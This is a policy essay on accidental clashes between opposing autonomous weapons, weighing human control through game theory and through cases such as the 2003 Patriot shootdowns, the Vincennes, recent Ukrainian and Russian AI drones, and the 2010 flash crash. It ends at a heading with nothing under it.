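# Accidental clashes between opposing autonomous weapons: when a shared risk makes mutual human control worth choosing

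## Autonomous weapons, human control and the choice two rivals face

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects targets and uses force against them without further human approval. Armed forces have reason to want such weapons because software can react faster than a person, and a drone that needs no operator keeps working when the enemy jams its radio link. But this independence also means that if two hostile states both field autonomous weapons, the weapons may open fire on each other when neither government wants a fight, and the shooting may spread before anyone stops it.

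One argument for keeping people in control of weapons relies only on each side's self-interest, whereas most proposals for arms restraint require each side to give up an advantage for the common good. An accidental clash between autonomous weapons would harm both sides, and if the harm is large enough, each would rather keep people in control than deploy such weapons, as long as its rival keeps people in control too. Nobody has measured that harm, so the argument depends on a chain of separate claims about machines, escalation and what governments believe about one another.

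### Where autonomy begins and control ends

Whether a weapon is autonomous depends on its function, whatever it looks like. A remotely operated drone may leave every decision about force to its operator, while some autonomous weapons use no artificial intelligence at all, as the Turkish broadcaster Anews explains in *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). In 2012, the US Defense Department similarly defined an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets" without further operator input, the Federation of American Scientists reported at the time. The department replaced that policy with *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 then ordered another update within 90 days, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS.

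Diplomats in Geneva work from a similar draft, and in November 2026 they gave themselves two more years to work out an international instrument (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). The *Rolling text* (2025) of the group of government experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) covers combinations of weapons and other components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) called the definition in the group's later draft workable and urged governments not to narrow it. According to a UN transcript of one session, the group's chair explained that a system which chooses its own objects within a given category still counts as autonomous. On that reading, a drone is autonomous if a person tells it to destroy fuel tanks and it picks the tank.

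Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* says that "autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning and that people routinely confuse semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and lethal autonomous systems.

Human control means that a person approves each engagement, or a tightly bounded set of engagements, and has the time, information and authority to refuse. This is stricter than most official definitions. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, Britain requires "appropriate human oversight", NATO requires "appropriate levels of judgment and care", and 42 states called for "meaningful human control" in a joint statement of September 2025. None of these phrases specifies how much time or information the person must have. A government could perhaps satisfy the vaguer ones with an officer who approves a mission and learns only afterward what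 it hit. That officer could not stop an accident in progress, so the looser standards are little help in preventing accidental clashes.

Major Danylo Polozhukhno of Ukraine's 21st unmanned systems regiment described an arrangement that does meet the strict standard. In remarks carried by the Ukrainian broadcaster Channel 24 in *Автономний український дрон таємно знищував російських солдатів*, he said that his unit's drones can lock on to a target, follow it and steer themselves over the last metres, but that a person always takes part. An operator who picks out a truck on a screen and sends the drone into it has approved that engagement, even though software flies the final stretch. The same drone becomes an autonomous weapon if it is sent to an area with orders to attack any truck it recognises and no operator is involved.

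An air-defence battery in automatic mode is harder to categorise. Its computer classifies incoming objects, and the battery fires at any that meet its rules unless a supervisor intervenes. The battery is autonomous by definition because nobody approves each shot, but whether the supervisor's power to veto shots amounts to human control depends on the circumstances. A crew that authorises fire for ten minutes, at missiles from one direction, through airspace it knows is empty of aircraft, has approved a tightly bounded set of engagements. If the crew instead leaves the mode on all day, with a few seconds to overrule each shot and only the computer's own label to judge by, it has only nominal control.

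### What is in use in late 2026

Most drones do not yet fight fully autonomously. Russia and Ukraine use machine vision at scale only in the last stage of an attack, to lock on to a target that an operator has already chosen, according to Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026), which summarises a *New York Times* investigation. Two reported attacks involved more autonomy than this.

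The older of them became public in June 2026, when Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who heads the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, told *New Scientist* that Ukrainian forces had launched ten quadcopters in a "Terminator" mode about two years earlier, near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in eastern Ukraine. The drones flew to a set area, searched it with onboard AI and attacked what they found. They sent back no video and took no commands. The Ukrainians then flew ordinary piloted drones over the area to see the result. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) quotes Kokhanovskyy's summary of what they saw: "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

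The claim that software picked out these soldiers rests on one man's account and an inspection after the event. Channel 24 notes that nobody had published video or other proof. Artillery and piloted drones also kill soldiers on this front, so finding bodies does not establish which weapon was used. Kokhanovskyy also has an interest in the story, since he builds such systems and wants Ukraine to relax its ban on fully autonomous targeting in the final stage. Small Wars Journal (2026), which reports his view of the ban, sensibly qualifies its discussion of the test with "if true". The opinion piece *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) instead treats the deaths as established.

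The evidence for the other attack is better, though it comes from a party to the war. On 6 July 2026 a small Russian Molniya drone exploded beside a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Ukrainian officers, drone specialists and forensic investigators told *The New York Times* that no person was guiding it. They said operators had sent the drone towards that station, and its onboard computer then chose its own aim point, probably a propane tank. The drone did not reach that point, and The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* adds that it failed to manoeuvre around a nearby building.

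Molniya drones that struck the city carried cameras but no antennas for an operator's signal, and the group of about six that included the fatal one transmitted nothing by radio. The missing antennas alone are weak evidence that the drones chose their own targets, because a drone can also fly a pre-programmed route, as the Polish daily Rzeczpospolita notes in *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*. The onboard computer is stronger evidence. It was an unencrypted Nvidia Jetson Orin, a module that costs a few hundred dollars, and the Ukrainian experts say they found on it terrain images for navigation and code showing which kinds of object the software had been trained to attack. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the module was its product, but the experts are the only source for what the software did. The reporters photographed modules in the wreckage of two other drones, and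 Meduza points out that the newspaper's article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at CSIS, called the attack the first documented case of its kind, though according to Rzeczpospolita she said this would be true only if the findings hold up.

If they do hold up, the drone was autonomous on the Geneva chair's reading, because people set the category of target and software chose the specific object. Neither attack set one autonomous weapon against another, so neither was the kind of accident at issue here. They are relevant because two enemies at war are both close to the decision. Ukraine is running its own tests in Crimea of systems that select targets independently, former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said. Its drones remain under human control largely because of the ban, which the government can change, and Ukrainian officials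 have talked with defence companies about loosening it.

### Three games two rivals might be playing

Reduce the situation to two states, A and B, with one decision each: keep human control, or deploy autonomy. Real policy comes in degrees, and a state may automate its air defence while people still direct its strike drones. The simplified version isolates how each side's decision bears on the other's. It has four possible outcomes for a side, and game theorists give the payoff from each, meaning how much the side values it, a conventional letter:

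- **T** is the payoff from being the only autonomous side. Its drones fly through jamming that stops the rival's.
- **R** is the payoff when both sides keep human control.
- **P** is the payoff when both sides deploy autonomy. Neither gains an edge over the other, and both have paid for the weapons.
- **S** is the payoff from being the only restrained side, whose drones fall to jamming while the rival's get through.

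All four leave out losses from accidents, and subtracting those losses can change the order of the payoffs. The order determines the game.

A side's best reply is the choice that gives it the higher payoff, given what the other side does. An equilibrium is a pair of choices that are best replies to each other, so neither side gains by changing its choice alone. Each cell in the tables lists A's payoff first, then B's. The payoffs are illustrative ranks, from 4 for a side's favourite outcome to 1 for its worst.

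In a **prisoner's dilemma** the order is T > R > P > S.

| | B keeps human control | B deploys autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps human control** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A deploys autonomy** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B keeps human control, A gets 3 by doing the same and 4 by deploying autonomous weapons. If B deploys, A gets 1 by holding back and 2 by deploying. A therefore deploys whatever it expects B to do. B reasons the same way, so both end with 2 when they could have had 3. Promises do not help in a single round, because a state that fully trusts its rival's promise still does better by breaking its own. The table assumes that mutual human control is better for each state than mutual autonomy, which a government could dispute. A state that would rather both sides had autonomous weapons than neither, say because machines spare its soldiers, faces no dilemma.

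In a **stag hunt** mutual restraint is each side's favourite outcome, and the order is R > T > P > S.

| | B keeps human control | B deploys autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps human control** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A deploys autonomy** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

This game differs from the prisoner's dilemma only in that the top two payoffs are swapped. If B keeps human control, A gets 4 by doing the same and 3 by deploying, so A does best to keep human control too. If B deploys, A gets 2 by deploying and 1 by keeping human control, so A still deploys. The game therefore has two equilibria, one where both sides keep human control and one where both deploy. Which one the rivals reach depends on what each expects the other to do.

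The name "stag hunt" comes from Jean-Jacques Rousseau, who in 1755 imagined hunters who can take a deer only if every one of them stays at his post. When a hare runs past, one hunter chases and catches it, and his companions lose the deer.

The American political scientist Robert Jervis applied the stag hunt to arms competition in "Cooperation under the Security Dilemma" (1978). The security dilemma is that many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. Jervis saw that in a stag hunt a state arms only for defensive reasons, because it fears the other will not hold back, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma it can also gain from exploiting the other's restraint. Reassurance can ease the fear, but it does not reduce the gain. He also listed what makes cooperation more likely: a better outcome from mutual cooperation, a smaller loss for a side that cooperates alone,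 a smaller gain from taking advantage of the other, a worse outcome when neither cooperates, and a stronger expectation on each side that the other will cooperate. A shared risk of accidents would favor cooperation in two of these ways, by reducing the gain from deploying alone and by making mutual deployment worse.

It might not affect both equally, so a third game matters. In **chicken**, the order is T > R > S > P, so mutual autonomy is the worst outcome for both rivals.

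| | B keeps human control | B deploys autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps human control** | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| **A deploys autonomy** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A does best to deploy and get 4. If B deploys, A does better to hold back and get 2 than to deploy and get 1. Leaving aside randomised strategies, the game has two equilibria, and in each one side deploys autonomous weapons while the other holds back. Each state wants to be the one that deploys, so the advantage goes to whichever deploys first and makes the decision look irreversible. Accidents that are terrible when both sides are autonomous but mild when only one is would push the rivals into this game, and the shared danger would encourage them to race to commit.

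### The argument from shared accident costs

According to the argument, the rivals begin in a prisoner's dilemma, which becomes a stag hunt once both governments take accidents into account. The argument rests on six premises.

1. **Opposing autonomous weapons will clash by accident.** Forces that operate near each other must produce fights that neither command meant to start, and often enough to matter.
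2. **Human control would prevent many such clashes.** People also fire by mistake, so only the accidents that autonomy adds can count against it.
3. **Some clashes would escalate.** A few lost drones are cheap, and a large expected cost has to come mostly from the cases that grow.
4. **Both sides pay.** A state that could leave the damage to its rival would have no reason of its own to hold back.
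5. **The cost exceeds the military gain.** A smaller cost makes deployment less attractive and leaves it the best reply all the same.
6. **Both governments know this and expect the other to act on it.** In a stag hunt a state that doubts its rival's restraint may still deploy, even if it would much prefer that neither did.

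## What an accidental engagement is, and how often machines and people cause one

Counting accidents between autonomous weapons, or saying how many a person would have prevented, requires a way to tell an accident from an ordinary attack. Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons, defines an unintended engagement as a use of force against people or objects that "commanders or operators did not intend to be the targets" of US operations. The term also covers collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow.

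The department has already widened this definition once. The 2012 wording, quoted in full by Scharre (2016) in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, covered only force that caused damage. Since the 2023 rewrite, a missile that narrowly misses a friendly aircraft also counts. The wording may have changed again, because the president's 90-day deadline for an update, set in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), passed on 3 September. In late July, Just Security still described the update as pending, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline.

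The word "intend" in the definition is hard to interpret. A gunner who destroys a friendly aircraft because he mistakes it for an enemy missile intends to hit the object on his screen, but he doesn't intend to hit a friendly aircraft. The definition therefore makes sense only if intent refers to a kind of target rather than a particular object on a display. With an autonomous weapon, it can only refer to a kind of target, because the commander never saw the object. In an example from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of tanks, which scatters before the drones arrive. If a drone then hunts down a lone tank that may or may not have belonged to the formation, it is hard to say whether the commander intended that attack.

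### What does not count, or counts differently

Fratricide is an unintended engagement of one's own or allied forces. It is the best-documented kind of accident because the military that fired usually has the wreckage, the witnesses and a reason to investigate. Fratricide can show how identification fails, but not that accidents between opponents harm both sides, because an air force that loses a jet to its own side's missile has not harmed its rival.

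A lawful strike with unwanted effects is not an unintended engagement. Suppose a commander attacks an ammunition depot and expects the blast to damage a warehouse next door. If the damage stays within what he expected and what the law permits, the weapon worked as he intended, even if he regrets damaging the warehouse.

Enemy deception is harder to classify. The Department of Defense lists decoys and spoofing (feeding a sensor false signals) among the causes of weapon failure, along with coding errors and human error. So if an enemy tricks a drone into attacking a neutral ship, the attack is an unintended engagement by the official definition. But the enemy wanted the attack and presumably gains from it, which makes it part of the military contest. Deception causes harm that neither rival chose only if a third party tricks them into firing on each other.

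Fewer engagements also count as accidental during a war, because an autonomous weapon that destroys an enemy drone has usually worked as intended. The same shot is an accident during a ceasefire, or in a crisis when both governments have told their forces to hold fire. Accidental clashes between rivals are thus mostly a danger when hostile forces operate close together without being at war, and in places that two warring governments have both decided not to attack.

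### How one error becomes many

In his study for the think tank CNAS, Scharre treats an unintended engagement as a loss of control. The risk depends on how likely that loss is and on the weapon's damage potential, which is the harm it does before a person can correct it. Damage potential grows with the weapon's power, its speed of attack, its ammunition, the area it can reach and the time that passes before someone steps in.

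That delay depends on the form of control. A semi-autonomous weapon waits for approval before each attack, so an operator who sees it hit the wrong thing can refuse the next attack. A supervised weapon carries on until its supervisor notices that something is wrong and stops it. When nobody can supervise the weapon, its owners may learn of the error only after it has finished its mission. Scharre calls the person in the loop a fail-safe whose main value is to keep a mistake from being repeated, and he does not claim that the person will prevent the first one.

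The American HARM missile homes in on a radar, while the Israeli Harpy flies over a wide area looking for one. Either can make only one wrong attack, because it destroys itself when it hits its target. A reusable drone with the same sensor and the same flaw could wrongly attack one radar after another.

A single software fault can cause many accidents, because copies of the same program tend to fail in the same way when they meet the same conditions. Human operators differ in training, temperament and tiredness, so one operator's mistake does not mean that the rest are about to make it. Scharre cites eight F-22 fighters that lost all their onboard computer systems at once when they crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific. The crossing was foreseeable, but testing had not revealed what the software would do there.

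Some invented numbers show how this changes the size of an accident. Say an army has 100 reusable drones with four missiles each, and a software update causes them to classify a common civilian truck as a military vehicle. Each drone finds and attacks such a truck every ten minutes. The army needs 20 minutes to notice the pattern and recall the fleet. The number of wrong attacks is then

100 drones × 0.1 attacks per minute × 20 minutes = 200.

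The fleet has enough ammunition to hit at most 400 trucks, and it cannot hit more than are within reach. If each drone destroyed itself on impact, the limit would be 100. An operator who made the same mistake while approving attacks one at a time would hit one truck and, with luck, realise the error when he saw the result. Halting the fleet after five minutes would reduce the number of trucks hit from 200 to 50, so how quickly the fleet is halted matters as much as its size.

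Scharre is arguing about weapons that, as he says, mostly did not exist when he wrote, and his evidence comes largely from other software. He reports industry averages of 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code, which rigorous testing has in some cases cut to between 0.1 and 0.5. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines, so even the better rates would leave between 2,000 and 10,000 errors in it. Few of those would cause a wrong shot, and the figures don't measure how often a fleet would fail together, but they make it implausible that testing could find every fault before the weapons meet an enemy.

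Neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following written rules, can also make mistakes that people would not. In one experiment that Scharre describes, image-recognition networks were given pictures that looked to people like static or wavy lines, and labelled them as animals and other objects with more than 99.6% confidence. The networks otherwise identified objects about as well as people do. An operator familiar with human mistakes would have had no reason to expect this one, and so no reason to keep the system away from conditions that might cause it.

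### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that fires at aircraft and missiles. Its crew can approve each launch or put the system in automatic mode. In the first two weeks of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen.

The first was a British Tornado, which a battery in Kuwait shot down on 23 March as it returned from a mission, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. According to the board of inquiry's findings, which the British Ministry of Defence published in 2004, the Patriot's computer had classified the descending jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The computer's criteria for such missiles were too broad for the threat in Iraq. The Tornado did not answer the battery's electronic identification request, probably because its transponder had a fault.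 The battery's crew lacked their full communications equipment, so they had a poor picture of the surrounding air traffic, and they had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

On 2 April another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. This time, perhaps no one decided to fire. According to *Army of None* (2018), Scharre's later book, the battery's display showed a ballistic missile that did not exist, and an officer ordered the launchers made ready in case they were needed. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready.

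Between the two shootdowns, a Patriot battery's radar locked on to an American F-16. The aircraft's warning system alerted the pilot, who mistakenly fired a missile at the battery, damaging the radar but hurting nobody.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance and published a summary in 2005. The board found that the system had done well against Iraqi missiles but identified friendly aircraft poorly. It also criticised operating the system largely automatically, with crews trained to trust the software.

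Both shootdowns were unintended engagements and fratricides. They support part of Scharre's argument, because two batteries of the same type mistook aircraft for missiles within eleven days, and the army had not corrected the weakness in between. But neither battery went on firing at one friendly aircraft after another. The crews may have stopped after seeing what had happened, or the conditions for the error may have been rare, and the two shootdowns alone are not enough to tell which.

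### The *Vincennes* in 1988

On 3 July 1988, while fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz, the American cruiser *Vincennes* fired two missiles at Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis combat system could track many aircraft at once and direct missiles against them, but Captain William Rogers, not Aegis, chose this target because he believed it was an Iranian F-14 fighter heading for his ship.

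Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who investigated for the US military, found that Aegis had worked as designed. Its recordings showed the airliner climbing and transmitting a civilian code, but crew members told Rogers that the aircraft was descending towards them and had transmitted a military code. The airliner was destroyed about seven minutes after take-off. Fogarty attributed the false reports to stress and to an unconscious tendency to distort the data to fit the attack the crew expected. Commander David Carlson, whose frigate *Sides* was tracking the same aircraft, later wrote that he had concluded it was not a threat.

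The shooting down of Flight 655 was an unintended engagement only in the sense that Rogers did not mean to hit a civilian airliner, since he certainly meant to shoot at the aircraft he hit. It was not fratricide, because American forces killed Iranian civilians. Washington had not decided on war with Iran, so the case is closer than the Patriot cases to an accidental clash between rivals.

### Whether anyone was in control

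Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's reports or recommendations without properly checking them against other evidence. It leads people to act on false alarms and to miss dangers the system didn't flag. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick demonstrated both errors in a simulated flight experiment, reported in "Does automation bias decision-making?" (1999). Participants with a very reliable but imperfect computer aid missed events that it failed to flag, and followed its wrong advice even when accurate instruments in front of them contradicted it. Participants without the aid did better at the monitoring task.

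These were volunteers at a simulator. A trained missile crew might be more careful, or it might be less careful because it has less time and could be killed if it hesitates over a real missile. The missile crew in the Tornado case had a minute, the computer's label and an unanswered request for identification, with no accurate instruments to consult. Trusting the label in those circumstances may be the best available choice, and better training against automation bias would not have given the crew the missing information.

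The Tornado case therefore counts against both autonomy and nominal human control. The error was in automatic classification, which an autonomous battery would also rely on, and such a battery would have had no reason to hold fire. The crew had the authority to refuse, but this did not help because they had no independent basis for refusing. They had little of the time or information that a controller also needs. The F/A-18 case counts more directly against autonomy, if the account in *Army of None* is right, because the system launched without anyone choosing to attack.

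The *Vincennes* case is a problem for the claim that human control prevents accidents. Rogers had authority, the correct data aboard his ship, and several minutes to decide, though he spent them in the middle of a gun battle. It seems fairest to say that people who had most of what they needed still killed 290 civilians. One could object that Rogers lacked information because his crew gave him the wrong reports. But if human control counts as real only when the humans get everything right, the claim that it prevents accidents is true only by definition.

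A machine would not necessarily have spared the people aboard. Aegis recorded the altitude correctly, but that record alone did not identify the aircraft as an airliner. The outcome would have depended on an automatic firing rule that nobody had written. A rule that took account of the climb and the civilian code might have prevented the shot, but a rule to shoot at any unidentified aircraft approaching a ship in combat would have led to the same deaths.

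The Pentagon's policy could allow more cases like the Tornado. Directive 3000.09 normally requires senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. It exempts supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed ships against sudden or massed attacks, provided that they target equipment and not people. Patriot and Aegis provide this kind of defense. The supervisor must be able to stop such a weapon before "unacceptable levels of damage occur", which for a missile aimed at a crewed aircraft means before the first shot.

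American planners also expect to rely more widely on human supervisors. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved an unpublished targeting doctrine that foresees AI systems starting actions while people monitor them, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The two accounts can both be true if the official was describing current practice and the doctrine describes future plans. But the volunteers in the flight simulator did badly when their role was to monitor.

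### The human baseline

Only the accidents that autonomy adds count against it. The relevant measure is therefore the excess accident loss, which is the expected loss from accidents under autonomy minus the expected loss when both sides keep human control. This excess could be negative if machines identify targets better than frightened or exhausted people. Shared accident losses would then give both rivals a reason to deploy autonomous weapons.

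*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes an accidental engagement caused by people. In August 2009 Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan, twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they wounded two Rangers. Ramos nevertheless opposes handing such decisions to machines, because he thinks close combat on the ground requires judgment that computers lack. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean and in orderly airspace.

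That concession matters because, outside a war, the autonomous weapons of two rivals are most likely to meet at sea or in the air. If Ramos is right, the human advantage is smallest there. Yet the Patriot crews and the crew of the *Vincennes* all misidentified aircraft in flight. Radar may detect an object clearly without reliably showing whose it is.

Such mistakes still happen with newer equipment. On 22 December 2024 the US cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea, US Central Command announced that day. Both aviators survived.

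On the front in Ukraine, soldiers often destroy friendly drones. They shoot at drones they cannot identify, jam every radio frequency at once, or cut the fibre-optic cables that carry commands to some drones, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN, which relays reporting by Business Insider. One soldier said that everyone in his unit carries scissors for the cables. Mykyta Rozhkov of Frontline Robotics, a Ukrainian company that makes drones and weapons, called friendly fire and friendly jamming one of the main causes of equipment losses at the front. He has a commercial interest in the subject because lost drones need replacing, and nobody has published a count that would test his claim.

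Many of these losses result from reasonable decisions made under uncertainty. A soldier who sees a drone less than 100 metres away coming at him, and cannot tell whose it is, may reasonably destroy it, because losing a friendly drone is less serious than the risk that a hostile one kills him. Better coordination would help more than better judgment. Some operators tell neighbouring units when and where they will fly, and Ukraine's battle-management system, Delta, has a layer for tracking Ukrainian drones. An autonomous gun connected to that information might make fewer mistakes than the soldier. Without it, the gun would have no better way to identify the drone and would act faster than he does.

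A hypothetical campaign shows when the excess is positive. Let the weapons have 10,000 encounters with things they should not attack. People get one encounter in 500 wrong, which produces 20 wrong attacks. Software gets only one in 1,000 wrong in the ordinary course, which produces 10. But there is also some chance that a fault shared by the whole fleet will appear during the campaign and cause many more before anyone can halt it. The expected number under autonomy is

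10 + (chance of a shared fault × wrong attacks before the halt).

| Chance of a shared fault | Wrong attacks before the halt | Expected total under autonomy | Excess over people's 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 12.5 | −7.5 |
| 5% | 200 | 20 | 0 |
| 20% | 200 | 50 | +30 |

These figures are invented. In each row, software is twice as accurate as people in an ordinary encounter, but that does not settle whether it is safer. In the middle row the averages are equal, but autonomy produces 10 wrong attacks in 19 campaigns out of 20 and 210 in the remaining one. A government could see several campaigns end with fewer accidents than people would have caused, and conclude from them that the machines were safer, before the fault first appeared.

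Two of the simplifications bias the comparison in opposite directions. Human errors are not always isolated, which raises the human baseline. Ramos's snipers, machine-gunners and radio intercepts all supported the same mistaken conclusion, and a single mistaken order can send a hundred operators against the wrong target. Autonomy, however, may increase the number of encounters, because an army that no longer needs an operator for each drone can fly more drones and keep them near the enemy for longer. If the encounters in the middle row doubled while the chance and size of a shared fault stayed the same, the expected total would rise from 20 to 30, and the excess from 0 to 10, even though the software was no worse.

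A count of wrong attacks also doesn't measure how much harm they do. Ukrainian soldiers may destroy many of their own drones and lose less money than one fighter jet costs, while a single wrong attack, on Flight 655, killed 290 people. For two rivals, the excess harm also includes the effects of reactions between their systems and of any fighting that follows, which friendly-fire records don't cover.

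### Rates that nobody can calculate

An error rate is the number of errors divided by the number of occasions on which an error could have happened. The Patriot campaign of 2003 is unusually well documented, but its error rate still depends greatly on what counts as an occasion. Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and shot down two friendly aircraft, so two of the eleven objects, or 18%, were friendly. However, the Defense Science Board pointed out that coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in an area with about 60 Patriot units, which gave the radars millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft. The error rate per opportunity was tiny. Neither figure gives the chance that a Patriot would misidentify an aircraft whose transponder had failed, which is more relevant to an encounter with a rival, whose aircraft would never send the friendly code.

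For most other weapons, even the raw numbers are missing. Nobody has published how many drones Ukrainian troops destroy by mistake, or how many friendly drones they correctly let pass. An operator who refuses a bad recommendation leaves no wreckage, so the accidents that human control prevents are the least likely to be recorded. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has disclosed little about which weapons it has reviewed under Directive 3000.09. The directive calls for reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still accomplishing the mission, but gives no number.

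Good records would solve only part of the problem. If a weapon makes no errors in *n* independent encounters, a rule of thumb puts its true error rate below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. Showing a rate below one in 10,000 would therefore take about 30,000 encounters without an error. The rule assumes that the encounters are independent and resemble future ones, and copies of one program working in familiar conditions may meet neither assumption. The hours the F-22s had flown on one side of the date line gave no information about what would happen when they crossed it. A first meeting with a rival's autonomous weapons could be a similarly new condition for both fleets.

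## How two opposing systems can fail together

An interaction failure is harm that two autonomous weapons cause by reacting to each other, even though each works as designed. In a malfunction, one system fails, such as when a sensor misreads an object or a missile launches without a command, and an engineer can find the cause by examining that system. After an interaction failure, an engineer could check both systems' logs and find that each had followed its rules throughout.

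A malfunction can start an interaction failure. For example, a false radar return on one side can set off a series of responses on both. Repairing the radar would remove that trigger, but the two systems would still respond to each other the same way if something else disturbed them.

### Two booksellers on Amazon

In the spring of 2011, two Amazon sellers were each asking more than a million dollars for a new copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print biology textbook, although used copies started at $35.54. The biologist Michael Eisen, whose lab wanted a copy, tracked the prices daily and worked out how the sellers set them (Eisen, 2011, *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*). Once a day, one seller, profnath, set its price to 0.9983 times that of the other, bordeebook, presumably to be slightly cheaper. Some hours later, bordeebook raised its price to 1.270589 times profnath's.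 Eisen guessed that bordeebook did not own the book and needed the margin to buy a copy elsewhere if anyone ordered one.

Either rule would have been reasonable if the other seller had kept its price fixed. Together, the two rules multiplied the price each round by

0.9983 × 1.270589 = 1.2684,

an increase of almost 27%. On the second day that Eisen watched, bordeebook's price reached $3,536,675.57. Eight more rounds at that rate give about $23.7 million, which matches the peak of $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. The next day profnath's price fell to $106.23, apparently because somebody had noticed, and bordeebook's followed it down to $134.97. If the loop had started from $134.97, it would have taken about 51 rounds, or seven weeks, to reach the peak.

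The same arithmetic applies to any two systems that respond in proportion to each other. Suppose A answers any level of activity by B with *u* times that level, and B answers A's with *v* times that level. Then

activity after *n* rounds = starting activity × (*u* × *v*)ⁿ.

Activity grows if the product *u* × *v* is greater than one, and dies away if it is less than one. The price of the book rose even though profnath always charged slightly less than bordeebook. Restraint on one side therefore does not prevent growth if the other side's response outweighs it. If bordeebook had set its price only 0.1% above profnath's, the product would have been 0.9993, and both prices would have slowly fallen.

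### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010 a much larger group of automated systems drove down the US stock market within minutes. The main share indices, already down more than 4% from the previous day's close, suddenly fell another 5 to 6% and recovered almost as quickly. The official account is *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings* (2010), by the staffs of the CFTC and SEC, the US agencies that regulate futures and share trading.

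Investors were already nervous about Greece's debts. The crash began in the market for E-Minis, futures contracts that track the S&P 500 share index, where the value of waiting buy orders had fallen by 55% since the early morning. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-Minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. Its program aimed to sell 9% as many contracts as had been traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. The sale took 20 minutes. In an earlier sale, the company had combined manual orders with programs that took account of price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours to sell.

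The first buyers were probably high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell very quickly and avoid holding much. They built up about 3,300 contracts, and between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 of them. They were also buying, so they traded nearly 140,000 contracts in that time. This raised the trading volume, which made the fund's program sell faster. The price fell by about 3% in four minutes. Other traders bought the cheap futures and sold the corresponding shares, which spread the fall to the stock market.

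From 2:45:13 to 2:45:27, the high-frequency traders mostly passed contracts among themselves. They traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up holding only about 200 more than they started with. Too few other traders wanted to buy the contracts and either keep them or offset them by selling shares. The value of waiting buy orders had dropped to less than 1% of its morning level, and the price fell another 1.7% in those few seconds.

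At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange halted E-Mini trading for five seconds. The safeguard acts when there may be too few orders to keep the price within a preset range, which for the E-Mini was six index points in either direction. During a halt, traders can place, change or cancel orders, but the exchange carries out no trades. It then sets a new opening price by auction (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, *The Flash Crash*, 2017). Selling pressure eased somewhat in those five seconds, and buyers returned. The price steadied once trading resumed and soon began to rise.

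The fund's program had sold about 35,000 contracts by then. It sold the other 40,000 by about 2:51, while prices were rising rapidly. The program's rule had helped drive the price down, but the price recovered while the program was still following it, so the damage depended on what the other traders were doing.

The condition for growth applies here too, at least roughly. The program sold 0.09 contracts for every contract traded in the previous minute. For this loop to grow, each contract it sold would have had to lead to more than 11 trades in the next minute, since 0.09 × 11.1 is about one. If each led to only five, the product would be 0.45 and the loop would fade, but total trading would still reach about 1.8 times the initial burst. A loop that fades can therefore still do harm if it starts when few buyers are left.

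Individual shares had a second crisis at about the same time. Many trading firms had systems that paused automatically after a sharp price move so that staff could check what was happening. Some firms then stopped trading altogether. Many orders were filled at a penny a share or less, or at prices as high as $100,000, because the only quotes left were placeholders that market makers had never expected anyone to use. These separate pauses removed buyers from a market that was still running, unlike the exchange's halt, which had stopped all E-Mini trading at once.

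### What the studies dispute

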